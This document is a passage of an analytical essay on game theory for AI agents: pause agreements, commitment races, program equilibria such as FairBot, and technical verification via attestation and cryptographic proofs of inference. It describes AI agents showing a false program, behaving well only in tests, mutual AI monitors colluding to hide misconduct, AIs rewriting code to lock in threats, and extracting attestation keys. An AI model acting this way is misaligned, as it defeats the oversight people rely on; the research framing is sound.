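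Even this standard becomes expensive to meet, because the inspectors have less and less time. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's figures, the cost reaches that limit about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement also can't start at the original cost if the follower, still six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

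These dates come from illustrative inputs, several taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also counts being overtaken as a strategic loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. The leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, so the breach is decisive only if a temporary lead is worth having.

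Detecting cheating in time also helps little if the victim would rather not respond. In the scenario, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a higher risk than in Gan's main example. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting, and the follower would know this. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after about six months the leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable. With the scenario's risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

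### Attacking before the balance shifts

An agent can also have a reason to attack before anyone has broken an agreement. In Fearon's model, B attacked a growing A because A could not bind itself to be moderate later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for this. War follows when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, meaning the value that the two would save by not fighting. For agents that care about the future almost as much as the present, this simplifies to

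Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning from one period to the next and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of it, B attacks when A's chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Speed matters because a period is the time between one round of bargaining and the next. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 3 points a month for ten months. If A and B can revise their terms every month, each shift is only 3 points, well short of 25, and B does better by conceding a little each time than by fighting. If they can revise their terms only once in those ten months, B faces a jump of 30 points and attacks. Software agents could run into this problem whenever their abilities change faster than the people responsible for them can negotiate. In the flash crash of 2010, automated trading moved markets within minutes.

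Powell shows that the same condition covers first-strike advantages. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) account of his argument, an agent with such an advantage must either strike or let the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. If A and B could each disable the other's network in a few seconds, the balance of power between them could change completely between one message and the next.

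Better observation wouldn't fix any of this, since both sides in Powell's model already have complete information. It may even make war start sooner. Powell accepts that Britain was deeply uncertain about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, but says it became less willing to make concessions as that uncertainty decreased. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the East that he didn't "see any way of accommodating him". Powell also cites Fearon's work on civil wars, in which the two sides often keep fighting after a few years, even though each usually has an accurate picture of the other by then. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

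Preventing this kind of war requires slowing the shift in power, compensating the side that is losing ground or making fighting more destructive. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the argument to a possible conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. He expects shifts in power to be especially dangerous there because AI abilities can jump suddenly as developers add data and computing power, and because AI systems may improve themselves. He proposes capping increases in capability, which would make Δ smaller, but someone would have to check that developers were respecting the cap.

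Powell's model assumes that the two sides want the same prize. When they may not, evidence about goals can help. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's interests conflict with its own, and that hedges by partially containing it. Under containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour is better evidence of good intentions. That evidence can be strong enough to prevent war even when the power shift is large. Preventive war then makes sense only if the rising state's goals are known to be incompatible with the declining state's.

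Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. Maintaining forces to deter an attack may cost more in the long run than fighting one war to remove the threat. A permanent inspection regime could make war tempting for the same reason if it were expensive enough.

### Weapons programmes that nobody can see

Power also shifts because a state decides to build a weapon, and a rival may be able to deter that decision. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from such military investment rather than from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that a weapons programme exists.

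A small game with invented payoffs shows how this happens. A decides whether to build a new weapon in secret, and B decides whether to attack before it could be ready. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| A builds | 3, −4 | −3, −2 |

If B can see whether A is building, it attacks when A builds and waits when A doesn't. A then gets −3 from building and 0 from not building, so A doesn't build and nobody fights.

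If B cannot see whether A is building, no stable peace is possible. A would build if it were sure that B would wait, and B would attack if it were sure that A was building. In equilibrium, A builds half the time and B attacks three-quarters of the time, so half of B's attacks hit A when it has built nothing.

Observation does not have to be perfect to prevent this. Suppose B has a sensor that never gives a false alarm. If it catches more than half of all programmes before they are finished, A no longer gains by building, and peace returns. A sensor that catches only 40% reduces the chance of war from 75% to 53%, but A builds more often, because B is less likely to attack when the sensor detects nothing.

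Observation works only if B can stop the programme once it sees it. If A's tool is software with copies on other machines, an attack may not remove it, so seeing the programme helps much less. Detection that takes longer than the breakout time doesn't help at all. Observation also cannot prevent a shift in power that nobody chose in order to gain an advantage, such as one caused by ordinary growth in computing power. A rival could see and deter a decision to start a large training run, but cheaper chips and better methods can make A stronger even while B watches, which leaves the two sides with Powell's problem.

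### The rush to commit

Agents can also create the shortage of time themselves. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences. They give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse for them, and make threats when they expect the other side to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, one driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. If the other driver does the same before seeing this, both crash.

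In such a race, an agent moves first if it commits itself before learning what the other has done, regardless of clock time. This gives it an advantage because an agent that already knows the other's move can only adapt to it, so two agents that have never met could already be racing.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each agent either commits to a tough demand blindly or looks at what the other is doing first. If one commits and the other looks first, the one that looks gives in and gets 1, while the other gets 3. If both look first, each gets 2. If both commit, they fight and get 0. When a share c of agents commit blindly, committing gets 3(1 − c) on average and looking first gets c + 2(1 − c). Committing is better as long as c is below one half, so about half of all agents end up doing it. A quarter of all meetings then end in a fight, and the average payoff is 1.5, compared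 with 2 if every agent looked first.

This can happen even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies and later find that they define bullying differently. One thinks a fair division follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33. If A has committed to fighting for 67 and B to fighting for 50, they go to war even though both were trying to be fair.

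Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI may not foresee this outcome and choose a better commitment, because the incentive to commit early works before the agent has had time to become wise. Others object that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He replies that an AI could make a threat irrevocable by altering its own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. It would help if agents refused to give in to threats, since nobody would then gain by making them. But a refusal has to be in place before the threat arrives, and two agents that refuse anything less than their own idea of a fair share are in the same position as A and B above. Kokotajlo calls his claims weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. How often the incentive to commit early would outweigh the incentive to learn more first is an open question.

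The most promising replies leave commitments open to later information. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, so that if the agents' first demands are incompatible, they move to a second bargaining procedure, and if necessary to a third. A and B might agree to share the shortfall equally, which would give A about 58 and B about 42. But A could have received 75 by demanding all 100, so this fallback rewards exaggeration. A waiting period could serve a similar purpose if commitments became binding only after each agent had seen the other's and had a chance to withdraw its own. The agents would need to agree on how long to wait and who decides last, or they would race over those terms instead.

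Another proposal, the surrogate goal, is meant to make threats harmless even if they are carried out. Clifton describes an AI designed to respond to a threat of some harmless act, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against something its owners value. A threatener could then get as much by threatening the harmless act, and carrying out that threat would do less damage. All these devices work only if the other agent can tell they are in place.

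### Whether an agent can afford to become transparent

AI agents might be able to solve many of these problems by redesigning themselves to be transparent to others. Clifton worries that an agent that stops to do this may fall behind, and he thinks this is most likely early on, when several AI systems are developing quickly at once. An early decision to stay opaque could then prevent cooperation that the agents would later have become capable of.

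The timing inequality gives a first test of this claim. Suppose A stops improving for 90 days to rebuild itself while B continues, and a fourfold lead is again decisive. If capabilities double every 120 days, B is 1.7 times as capable as A when A finishes, so A can still compete. If they double every 30 days, B is eight times as capable, and its lead is decisive. The pressure Clifton describes is therefore strong when a redesign takes more than about two doubling times and fairly weak when it takes much less.

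Transparency might instead make A permanently slower. The table assumes that A and B start level and that B doubles every 60 days.

| A's doubling time | Time until B has a fourfold lead |
|---|---|
| 66 days (10% longer) | 1,320 days |
| 75 days (25% longer) | 600 days |
| 120 days (twice as long) | 240 days |

A small handicap leaves years in which to reach an agreement, and a large one leaves months.

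An agent that starts ahead has more room to slow down. In Gan's model, a leader is never overtaken as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, not counting what the follower copies. With Gan's figures, the leader could stay ahead while using less than 1% of its computing power, instead of 50%, to make its AI more capable. But if slowing down narrows the gap, the leader would have less time to respond to a later breach. The result also assumes that the follower copies no more than before, but a leader that allowed inspection might reveal some of its methods. The follower has little room to slow down, and the same is true of two equally capable agents.

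A can offset these losses with deals that only a transparent agent can make. If the deals raise its growth rate enough, it isn't overtaken. An agent that gives up 20% of its growth rate to be transparent needs deals that raise the remaining rate by 25% to make up the difference.

Avoiding a race may matter more than growth. In the arming game, peace gives each agent 3 and a race gives each 1. Suppose A expects a peaceful deal if it completes its redesign, but thinks B has a probability π of gaining a decisive lead first, which would leave A with 0. Attempting the redesign is better than racing if 3(1 − π) > 1, so A should accept a risk of up to two in three. If being caught behind would instead leave A with −3, it should accept a risk of no more than one in three. The lower payoff that raises A's trust threshold therefore also makes A less willing to spend time earning B's trust.

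The agents could avoid this choice by pausing to redesign themselves at the same time, so that neither fell behind. They would have to verify the pause before the redesign had made either of them transparent. But A can see whether B's data centres are running at full power without reading B's goals, and such crude checks only need to work until the redesign is finished. A joint pause would not help early systems that can already start a destructive conflict but don't yet know how to redesign themselves.

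## Theory of agents that can read each other's programs

Suppose A and B complete that redesign, and each can now read the other's program before acting. Game theorists call this a program game. Each agent's owner submits a program, which receives the other program's text as input and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. For A and B, cooperating means holding back and defecting means arming.

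Program games matter most in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by defecting even if it trusts the other to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An owner who submits a program instead of choosing an action directly can make cooperation depend on the other program's code.

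### Cooperating with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) proposed that both owners submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to a 1984 paper by McAfee. The program needs its own text to make the comparison. If nobody supplies that text, the owner can write a program that reproduces its own text, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls a quine.

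If both owners submit this program, each gets 3. If B's owner submits a different program, A's program will defect because the texts differ, so B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. To get 5, B would need a program that is identical to A's and still defects, and no such program exists. Neither owner can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

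The rule compares the programs' text, so it can treat two programs that do the same thing as different. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written several papers on program games, gave examples on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026, *49*). One owner might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate". Either change makes both programs defect, and both owners get a payoff of 1 even though they wanted the same thing. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. In an early tournament, as Oesterheld remembers it, many programs searched their opponent's code for a particular word, and the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

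Tennenholtz also showed that programs of this kind can make any outcome stable as long as each player gets at least what it could secure for itself if the other tried to minimize its payoff. This result is called a folk theorem, after a family of similar results about repeated games. A stable outcome need not be fair. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs here, the first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program will always defect if the first submits any other program, which would leave the first with at most 1.

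### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that considers how the other program will behave instead of comparing their texts. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return, so it never gets 0.

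The outcome is harder to work out when two FairBots meet, because each one's action depends on what it can prove about the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gives the answer. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose a proof of C exists. Each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so C will be true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the text of the two programs, so it amounts to a proof of the sentence "if C has a proof, then C is true".
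3. Löb's theorem says that if one can prove this sentence about a statement, one can also prove the statement itself. C therefore has a proof.
4. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

The sentence in step 2 needs justification because a formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove such a sentence only for some statements, and C is one of them because of how the FairBots behave.

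*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines why the theorem holds in a case like this. The argument uses a sentence S, defined as "if S has a proof, the agents will cooperate". If S has a proof, the agents can check it and combine it with S to prove that they will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. This shows that if S has a proof, the agents cooperate, which is S itself. S is therefore proved, so the agents cooperate.

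Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate without having identical code, even if their owners wrote them in different programming languages. The programs also don't need unlimited time. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a fixed length, provided that length is large enough. Searching every possible proof in alphabetical order would still take impossibly long, but Critch and colleagues note that a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second.

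FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and correct it in PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a cold virus could be said to "cooperate" by not mutating into something worse, and nobody feels obliged to repay it. In an arms race, though, PrudentBot would arm against a pacifist, so a peaceful agent that wants to be safe from such programs has to show that its restraint is conditional.

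Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. The owner of an unconditional cooperator may have chosen it at random from several programs, including some that cooperate only with opponents that would not have exploited the unconditional cooperator.

### When trust is the worse policy

Critch and colleagues compare two programs that search for proofs up to a limited length. The first, a version of FairBot, defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. The second cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. If they can search long enough proofs, two programs of the first kind cooperate with each other, while two of the second kind defect. Most people would expect the second kind to be better at maintaining cooperation, and it never exploits a cooperator.

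The reasoning is the same as for FairBot, with defection in place of cooperation. If there is a proof that both trusting programs will defect, each finds it and defects. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both defect. The argument does not depend on which action is better for the agents, so each program ends up taking whichever action it searches for a proof of.

A sentence that refers to itself, like S, lets a proof deal with an endless chain of proofs about proofs all at once. Intuition misleads here because people assume that a proof must follow the chain link by link. To prove that the other will defect, a program would then have to prove that the other proves that the first will defect, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Both searches would fail, so the trusting programs would cooperate and the suspicious ones would defect. When Critch and colleagues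 gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members around five minutes to discuss the suspicious pair, about 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

If the programs have large enough limits, Löb's theorem settles every meeting in this table except the one between a suspicious program and a trusting one:

| First program | Second program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Defects unless it proves the other will cooperate | The same | Both cooperate |
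| Cooperates unless it proves the other will defect | The same | Both defect |
| Defects unless it proves the other will cooperate | Cooperates unless it proves the other will defect | The first defects, the second cooperates |
| Cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the other will too" | The same | Both cooperate |
| Defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other will defect" | The same | Both defect |

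Critch and colleagues could only conjecture the third result. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since proved it for one proof system and checked the argument by computer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must act in opposite ways. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

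A program's behavior also depends on how long a proof it can read. A trusting program limited to proofs of ten characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the other will defect is that short. If it can read proofs of a billion characters, it finds one and defects. The higher limit protects it in this case, but causes two trusting programs to defect against each other.

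Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions about to open themselves to inspection should first change their policy from "cooperate until we are sure they are hostile" to "cooperate once we are sure they will". If A and B had been keeping the peace by giving each other the benefit of the doubt, becoming transparent could set off an arms race. The theorem covers only programs that decide by searching for proofs. Its application to institutions is an analogy, and nobody has shown that a state or a trained neural network would fail in the same way.

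### Cooperating by simulation

Proofs about large programs are hard to find, so it would be simpler for each program to run the other and copy what it does. But if both do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates with a small probability e without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its action.

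When two of these programs meet, the simulations form a chain, but at each level the program has a chance e of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. If e is 0.1, the chain takes (1 − e)/e = 9 simulations on average and has about a 0.5% chance of going beyond 50 levels. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies this, and so on back to the top. Both agents therefore cooperate and get 3.

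Now let B's owner submit a program that always defects. With probability e, A's program cooperates blindly and B gets 5. Otherwise A's program sees the defection in the simulation and defects too, which gives B 1. On average B gets

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is no more than the 3 that B would have got by cooperating as long as e is at most 1/2.

A program that cheats only some of the time can do better than an outright defector. If B's program cooperates with probability q, A's cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and B gets

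1 − q + (4 − q)(e + (1 − e)q).

At e = 1/2, a program that cooperates half the time gets 3.125, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. Always cooperating (q = 1) is B's best choice only if e is at most 1/3. Reducing e further lowers the payoff from cheating but takes more computation. At e = 0.01, a program that always defects gets only 1.04, while two honest programs need 99 simulations on average to cooperate.

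Filan objected that this back-and-forth seems wasteful. Oesterheld replied that a program could first analyse the other's code, recognise the pattern and skip to the result. Programs that use the two different repairs also cooperate with each other. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too". It can prove this easily about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so both cooperate.

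Simulation has a practical advantage for AI systems built from neural networks, which people find hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that a program can simulate another without being able to interpret it. The paper also finds that simulations can multiply when there are more than two agents. With three agents, each simulation starts two more unless it stops, which it does with probability e, so it produces 2 − 2e new ones on average. At e = 0.1, that means about 360 simulations at the tenth level, and the number keeps growing. The published version (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that a shared source of randomness solves this problem and allows a folk theorem for simulating programs. Without shared randomness, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

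### Disclosing secrets on a condition

In the games described so far, the owners know each other's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program games to agents with private information, such as their strength. These agents can reveal a fact on condition that the other agent doesn't exploit it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the condition matters. A and B are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20, as in Fearon's example. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak and would win a war 30% of the time. Otherwise B is strong and would win 70% of the time. After costs, war is worth $10 to a weak B and $50 to a strong one. If A offers $10, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which gives A 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = $74 on average. Offering $50 would guarantee peace but leave A with $50, so A offers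 $10 and accepts a 20% risk of war.

A strong B could prevent this war by proving its strength. But suppose the only proof is the intrusion tool itself, and that A could study the tool and patch its network until B was weak. B would then have to settle for $10, so it does better to keep the tool secret and fight for $50.

If the agents can read each other's programs, B has a third option. Its program can check A's program and hand over the tool only if A's program will then offer $70 and will not use the tool to patch A's network. B gets $70 instead of $50, and A gets $30 instead of $10. A's owner has reason to submit a program that passes this check, because it raises A's average from $74 to $78.

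DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this setting, giving conditions under which the agents can avoid all waste, whatever their private information. They also describe programs that nearly achieve this. Their result covers wars caused by secrets, including secrets that are dangerous to reveal. Because the programs bind the agents, an agent can also promise not to exploit what another discloses, which would otherwise be a commitment problem of its own.

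The result requires that B be able to prove the fact it discloses. A's program must also be unable to pass the tool on to A's owner; otherwise, B's weak spot is exposed as soon as the game ends. Finally, the two programs must agree on what a strong B deserves. If B's program holds out for $80 and A's will offer no more than $70, B keeps its secret and they fight.

### Is it the real program?

Everything above assumes that the program A reads is the one that will act. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their model.

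B might show A a peaceful program and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues consider a case where each player can replace its program with one that the other cannot tell apart from the original, and can make the replacement take any action the player chooses. They prove that, if the owners don't choose programs at random, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents arm. In a stag hunt, peace remains possible, but reading B's program no longer helps A find out whether B is in a stag hunt.

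A may not need to catch every swap to deter B. Suppose A detects a swap with probability s and defects when it does. B then gets 5 from an undetected swap and 1 from a detected one, an average of 5 − 4s. Once s reaches 1/2, this is no better than the 3 B gets by being honest. If being the only one armed were worth 9 to B, s would have to reach 3/4. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs are attempts to raise s. But a modest s deters only agents that care about being caught, and an agent that gains enough from a single successful attack would still take the chance.

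Running tests on B's program is a weaker check than reading it. If A only sees how the program behaves in test cases, B can submit one that behaves well in those and differently everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can prevent this only if the program can't distinguish them from real interactions. In Oesterheld's construction it can't, because the simulated program gets exactly the same input as the real one. An AI agent with a clock and an internet connection would have many more clues about whether it was being tested.

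Partial knowledge of an opponent can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs incomplete information about their opponents, and had each program cooperate only if it was sufficiently confident that it faced a suitable partner. When the programs required 80% confidence, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed if the information removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but not if it removed 47%. At 48%, every simulated population reached that equilibrium. The threshold was 14% or lower for programs that required only 50% confidence, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, but more cautious agents need better evidence, as with the trust threshold in the arming game.

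Even if B shows A its real program, that program may not control what B does. The robots that exchange code before pressing a button raised this problem, as did the agent that hands the job to another machine before inspection. The problem disappears when the program's output is itself the act. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) mentions smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can look at each other. A smart contract that holds B's deposit also pays it out, so nothing else has to carry out its decision. A promise not to build an intrusion tool is much harder to put in this form, because A would have to know about every machine that B could use. Dai's proposal that both agents hand all their assets to a jointly built system would solve this, but neither agent would have anything of its own left.

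Finally, B's owner might replace the program after A has read it. This can't happen in the theory, because the programs run as soon as the owners submit them. In a lasting agreement, A would have to inspect the program often enough to notice a replacement and respond before B gained a decisive advantage. The agents could also divide a large deal into small rounds with an inspection before each, so that B could exploit a replacement for only one round. Alternatively, a third party that both trust could hold and run the programs. B's owner could also lock its program against changes, but it then couldn't fix mistakes, and A would have to verify the lock.

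An owner must also be willing to let others read the program. Oesterheld's example of a natural use is a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to give to other charities. Trading firms already let programs decide for them but keep the code secret, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Rival military programs fall somewhere between these two cases, and a state might reasonably fear that its enemy would gain more from inspecting the program than from the agreement.

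### Threats, collusion and too many possible agreements

A readable program makes a threat as believable as a promise. In the earlier example of agents that rush to commit to a tough demand, if B couldn't read A's code, B might doubt that A would fight over a refusal, since fighting would leave A with nothing. If B can read that A's program will fight regardless of the consequences, B gives in. The unequal 3.8 and 1.8 split in Tennenholtz's folk theorem works similarly. One program defects unless it gets the better side of the deal, and the other program's owner can see that arguing is useless.

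Leskelä observed that the target of a threat has no reason to help prove that the threat is real. B could refuse to read A's program, or submit a program that never gives in to threats. But if B refuses to read anything, it also gives up the agreements that reading makes possible. To keep them, B would need to examine A's program for promises while ignoring threats. A also has an advantage if its program is fixed and public before B's owner has written one, because A can then choose its terms and B's owner can only respond.

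Cooperation between two agents can also harm others. Critch and colleagues mention that earlier theorists saw price competition as one use for readable commitments, and two sellers whose pricing programs could read each other might keep prices high without their owners ever meeting. Duclaux and colleagues worry about developers using AI systems to monitor one another. If each system is tempted to report the other but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation keeps the misconduct hidden. In the experiments with partial information, greater transparency between programs led to more mutual cooperation. So people who rely on two agents to monitor each other may want those agents to know as little about each other as possible, even though the same ignorance makes an arms race between rivals more likely.

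Agents that can read each other's programs still have to settle on an agreement. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the program game, because no program can do better than defect against one that always defects. With full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among their eight programs. One had complete cooperation, one had complete defection, and in the third both programs cooperated in 11 out of 18 meetings. When they simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, every population that started from a random mix ended up cooperating. That is encouraging, but full cooperation is the obvious target in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. Barasz and colleagues concede that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem and don't help solve it.

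Suppose each owner writes a program that defects unless it gets 3.8 and the other gets 1.8. Each program reads the other's demand perfectly, but both defect and get 1. A gentler response, which Oesterheld raised with Filan, is to punish greed only enough to make it unprofitable. If A's program cooperates only 60% of the time, B's can cooperate 75% of the time. A then gets 2.95, slightly less than the 3 it would get from full cooperation, and B gets 2.2 instead of the 1 it would get if both defected. This preserves most of the benefit of cooperation. But B's owner has to decide in advance what counts as a fair share, and Oesterheld says it is unclear how severely a program should punish small departures from it. If A's owner sincerely has a different idea of fairness, each program will keep punishing the other for an offer that the other's owner considers reasonable.

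## Technical tests: what can be proved about another system

In program games, A can read and understand the program B will run. But today's AI agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can tell what an agent's goals are by reading its weights. A therefore has to gather evidence for each claim about B separately, and the claims it cares about most are the hardest to test.

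| What A wants to know | Test | What A must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent a message | Digital signature | Nobody else has B's key |
| Which model a machine is running | Attestation | The chip has kept its key secret |
| Whether that model wrote an answer | Proof of inference | B acts on the answer, and no other model overrides it |
| How B trained the model, and with how much computing power | Training proofs, chip counts | B has declared all its machines |
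| What the model is aiming at | Behavioural tests, probes, audits | The model would act the same way if the stakes were real |

Each test has a kernel, which is the mechanism that A can inspect, and a context, which is everything else A must believe for the result to mean anything. If B locks its intrusion tool in a vault for a year, the kernel is the lock, which A can examine. The context includes the assumption that B has no second copy of the tool, which A can't verify by examining the lock.

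### Who is speaking and what is running

To sign a message, B computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the message. B combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature, and A uses B's public key to check that the signature matches the message. An ordinary computer does this in well under a millisecond. A still has to trust that the public key belongs to B and that nobody has stolen the private key.

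Attestation extends the idea to the software on a distant machine:

1. A protected part of the chip hashes the software as it loads. It can hash the model's weights too.
2. A sends a random number, so that B cannot reuse an old reply.
3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that its manufacturer built in.
4. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software B promised to run.

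Changing a single weight changes the hash, so A would notice if B loaded a different model. But the hash only identifies the model, so A has to find out in some other way whether that model is dangerous.

Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how two countries could use it to test a model. Both countries approve the testing code, which runs in a sealed part of the machine so that neither sees the other's secrets. Matching hashes then show that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

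Attestation is vulnerable because B owns the machine and can take it apart. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, B could sign a false report about what software it is running. A also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is harder if the factory is in B's country.

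### Proving that an answer came from a model

A cryptographic proof of inference (inference means running a trained model) doesn't depend on a chip keeping a secret. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system of this kind, which would work between A and B as follows:

1. B converts its model to whole-number arithmetic, so that the same input always gives exactly the same output.
2. B publishes a commitment to the weights, a short hash that fixes every one of them.
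3. A sends a prompt and a random number. The random number determines any chance choices the model makes between words.
4. B runs the model, records every intermediate result and commits to the record.
5. B proves that each result follows from the ones before it. A checks the proof against the commitments without seeing the weights.

The last step works because checking a random point is very likely to expose a false calculation. The proof expresses the calculation as polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points. If the degree is 3 and the test point is drawn at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, a false claim passes with a probability of at most 3/2¹²⁴. B cannot pick a point where a false claim would pass, because a hash of everything it has already committed to determines the point. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for each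 round of the complete protocol, under the usual assumptions about hash functions.

Solberg proved a run of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proving the run takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. If an agent handled a million tokens a day in requests of this length, proving all of them would take about six hours and cost $16. Two states could easily afford that for an agent that negotiates on their behalf, though not for everything their data centres do.

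The proof covers only the whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next word matches the original's 86.3% of the time. B would therefore have to use the whole-number version in its real dealings for the proof to apply to them. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, meaning that its proofs reveal more than whether the claim is true. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Producing that many would take less than three months at the rate above.

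Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and has handled a model with about 400 billion of them, according to Solberg. By default, each proof covers a single token. FlashProve also doesn't check the model's random choices, and if B cut a reply short, the proof would pass as that of a shorter reply. A could then miss a condition that changes the reply's meaning.

Checks that need less computation prove less. Someone with the weights could check an output by running the model again, but ordinary arithmetic on AI chips gives slightly different results from one run to the next, and one changed word changes all the words after it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to the whole calculation but reveal only one path of neurons through it. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.44, while zkLLM, an earlier full proof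 system, needs 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights. Checking a single path can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

Even the full proof shows only what the committed model wrote. If the model wrote "we will hold back", A knows beyond reasonable doubt that it did, but the sentence is still cheap talk. No proof about the output can establish whether that output controls what B does. This is the true-copy problem from program games.

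### Training and computing power

A might instead ask how B made its model. Proving this takes much more computation, because training repeats the calculation many times and adjusts the weights each time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. The paper describes proving a large language model's full training as impractical with current techniques.

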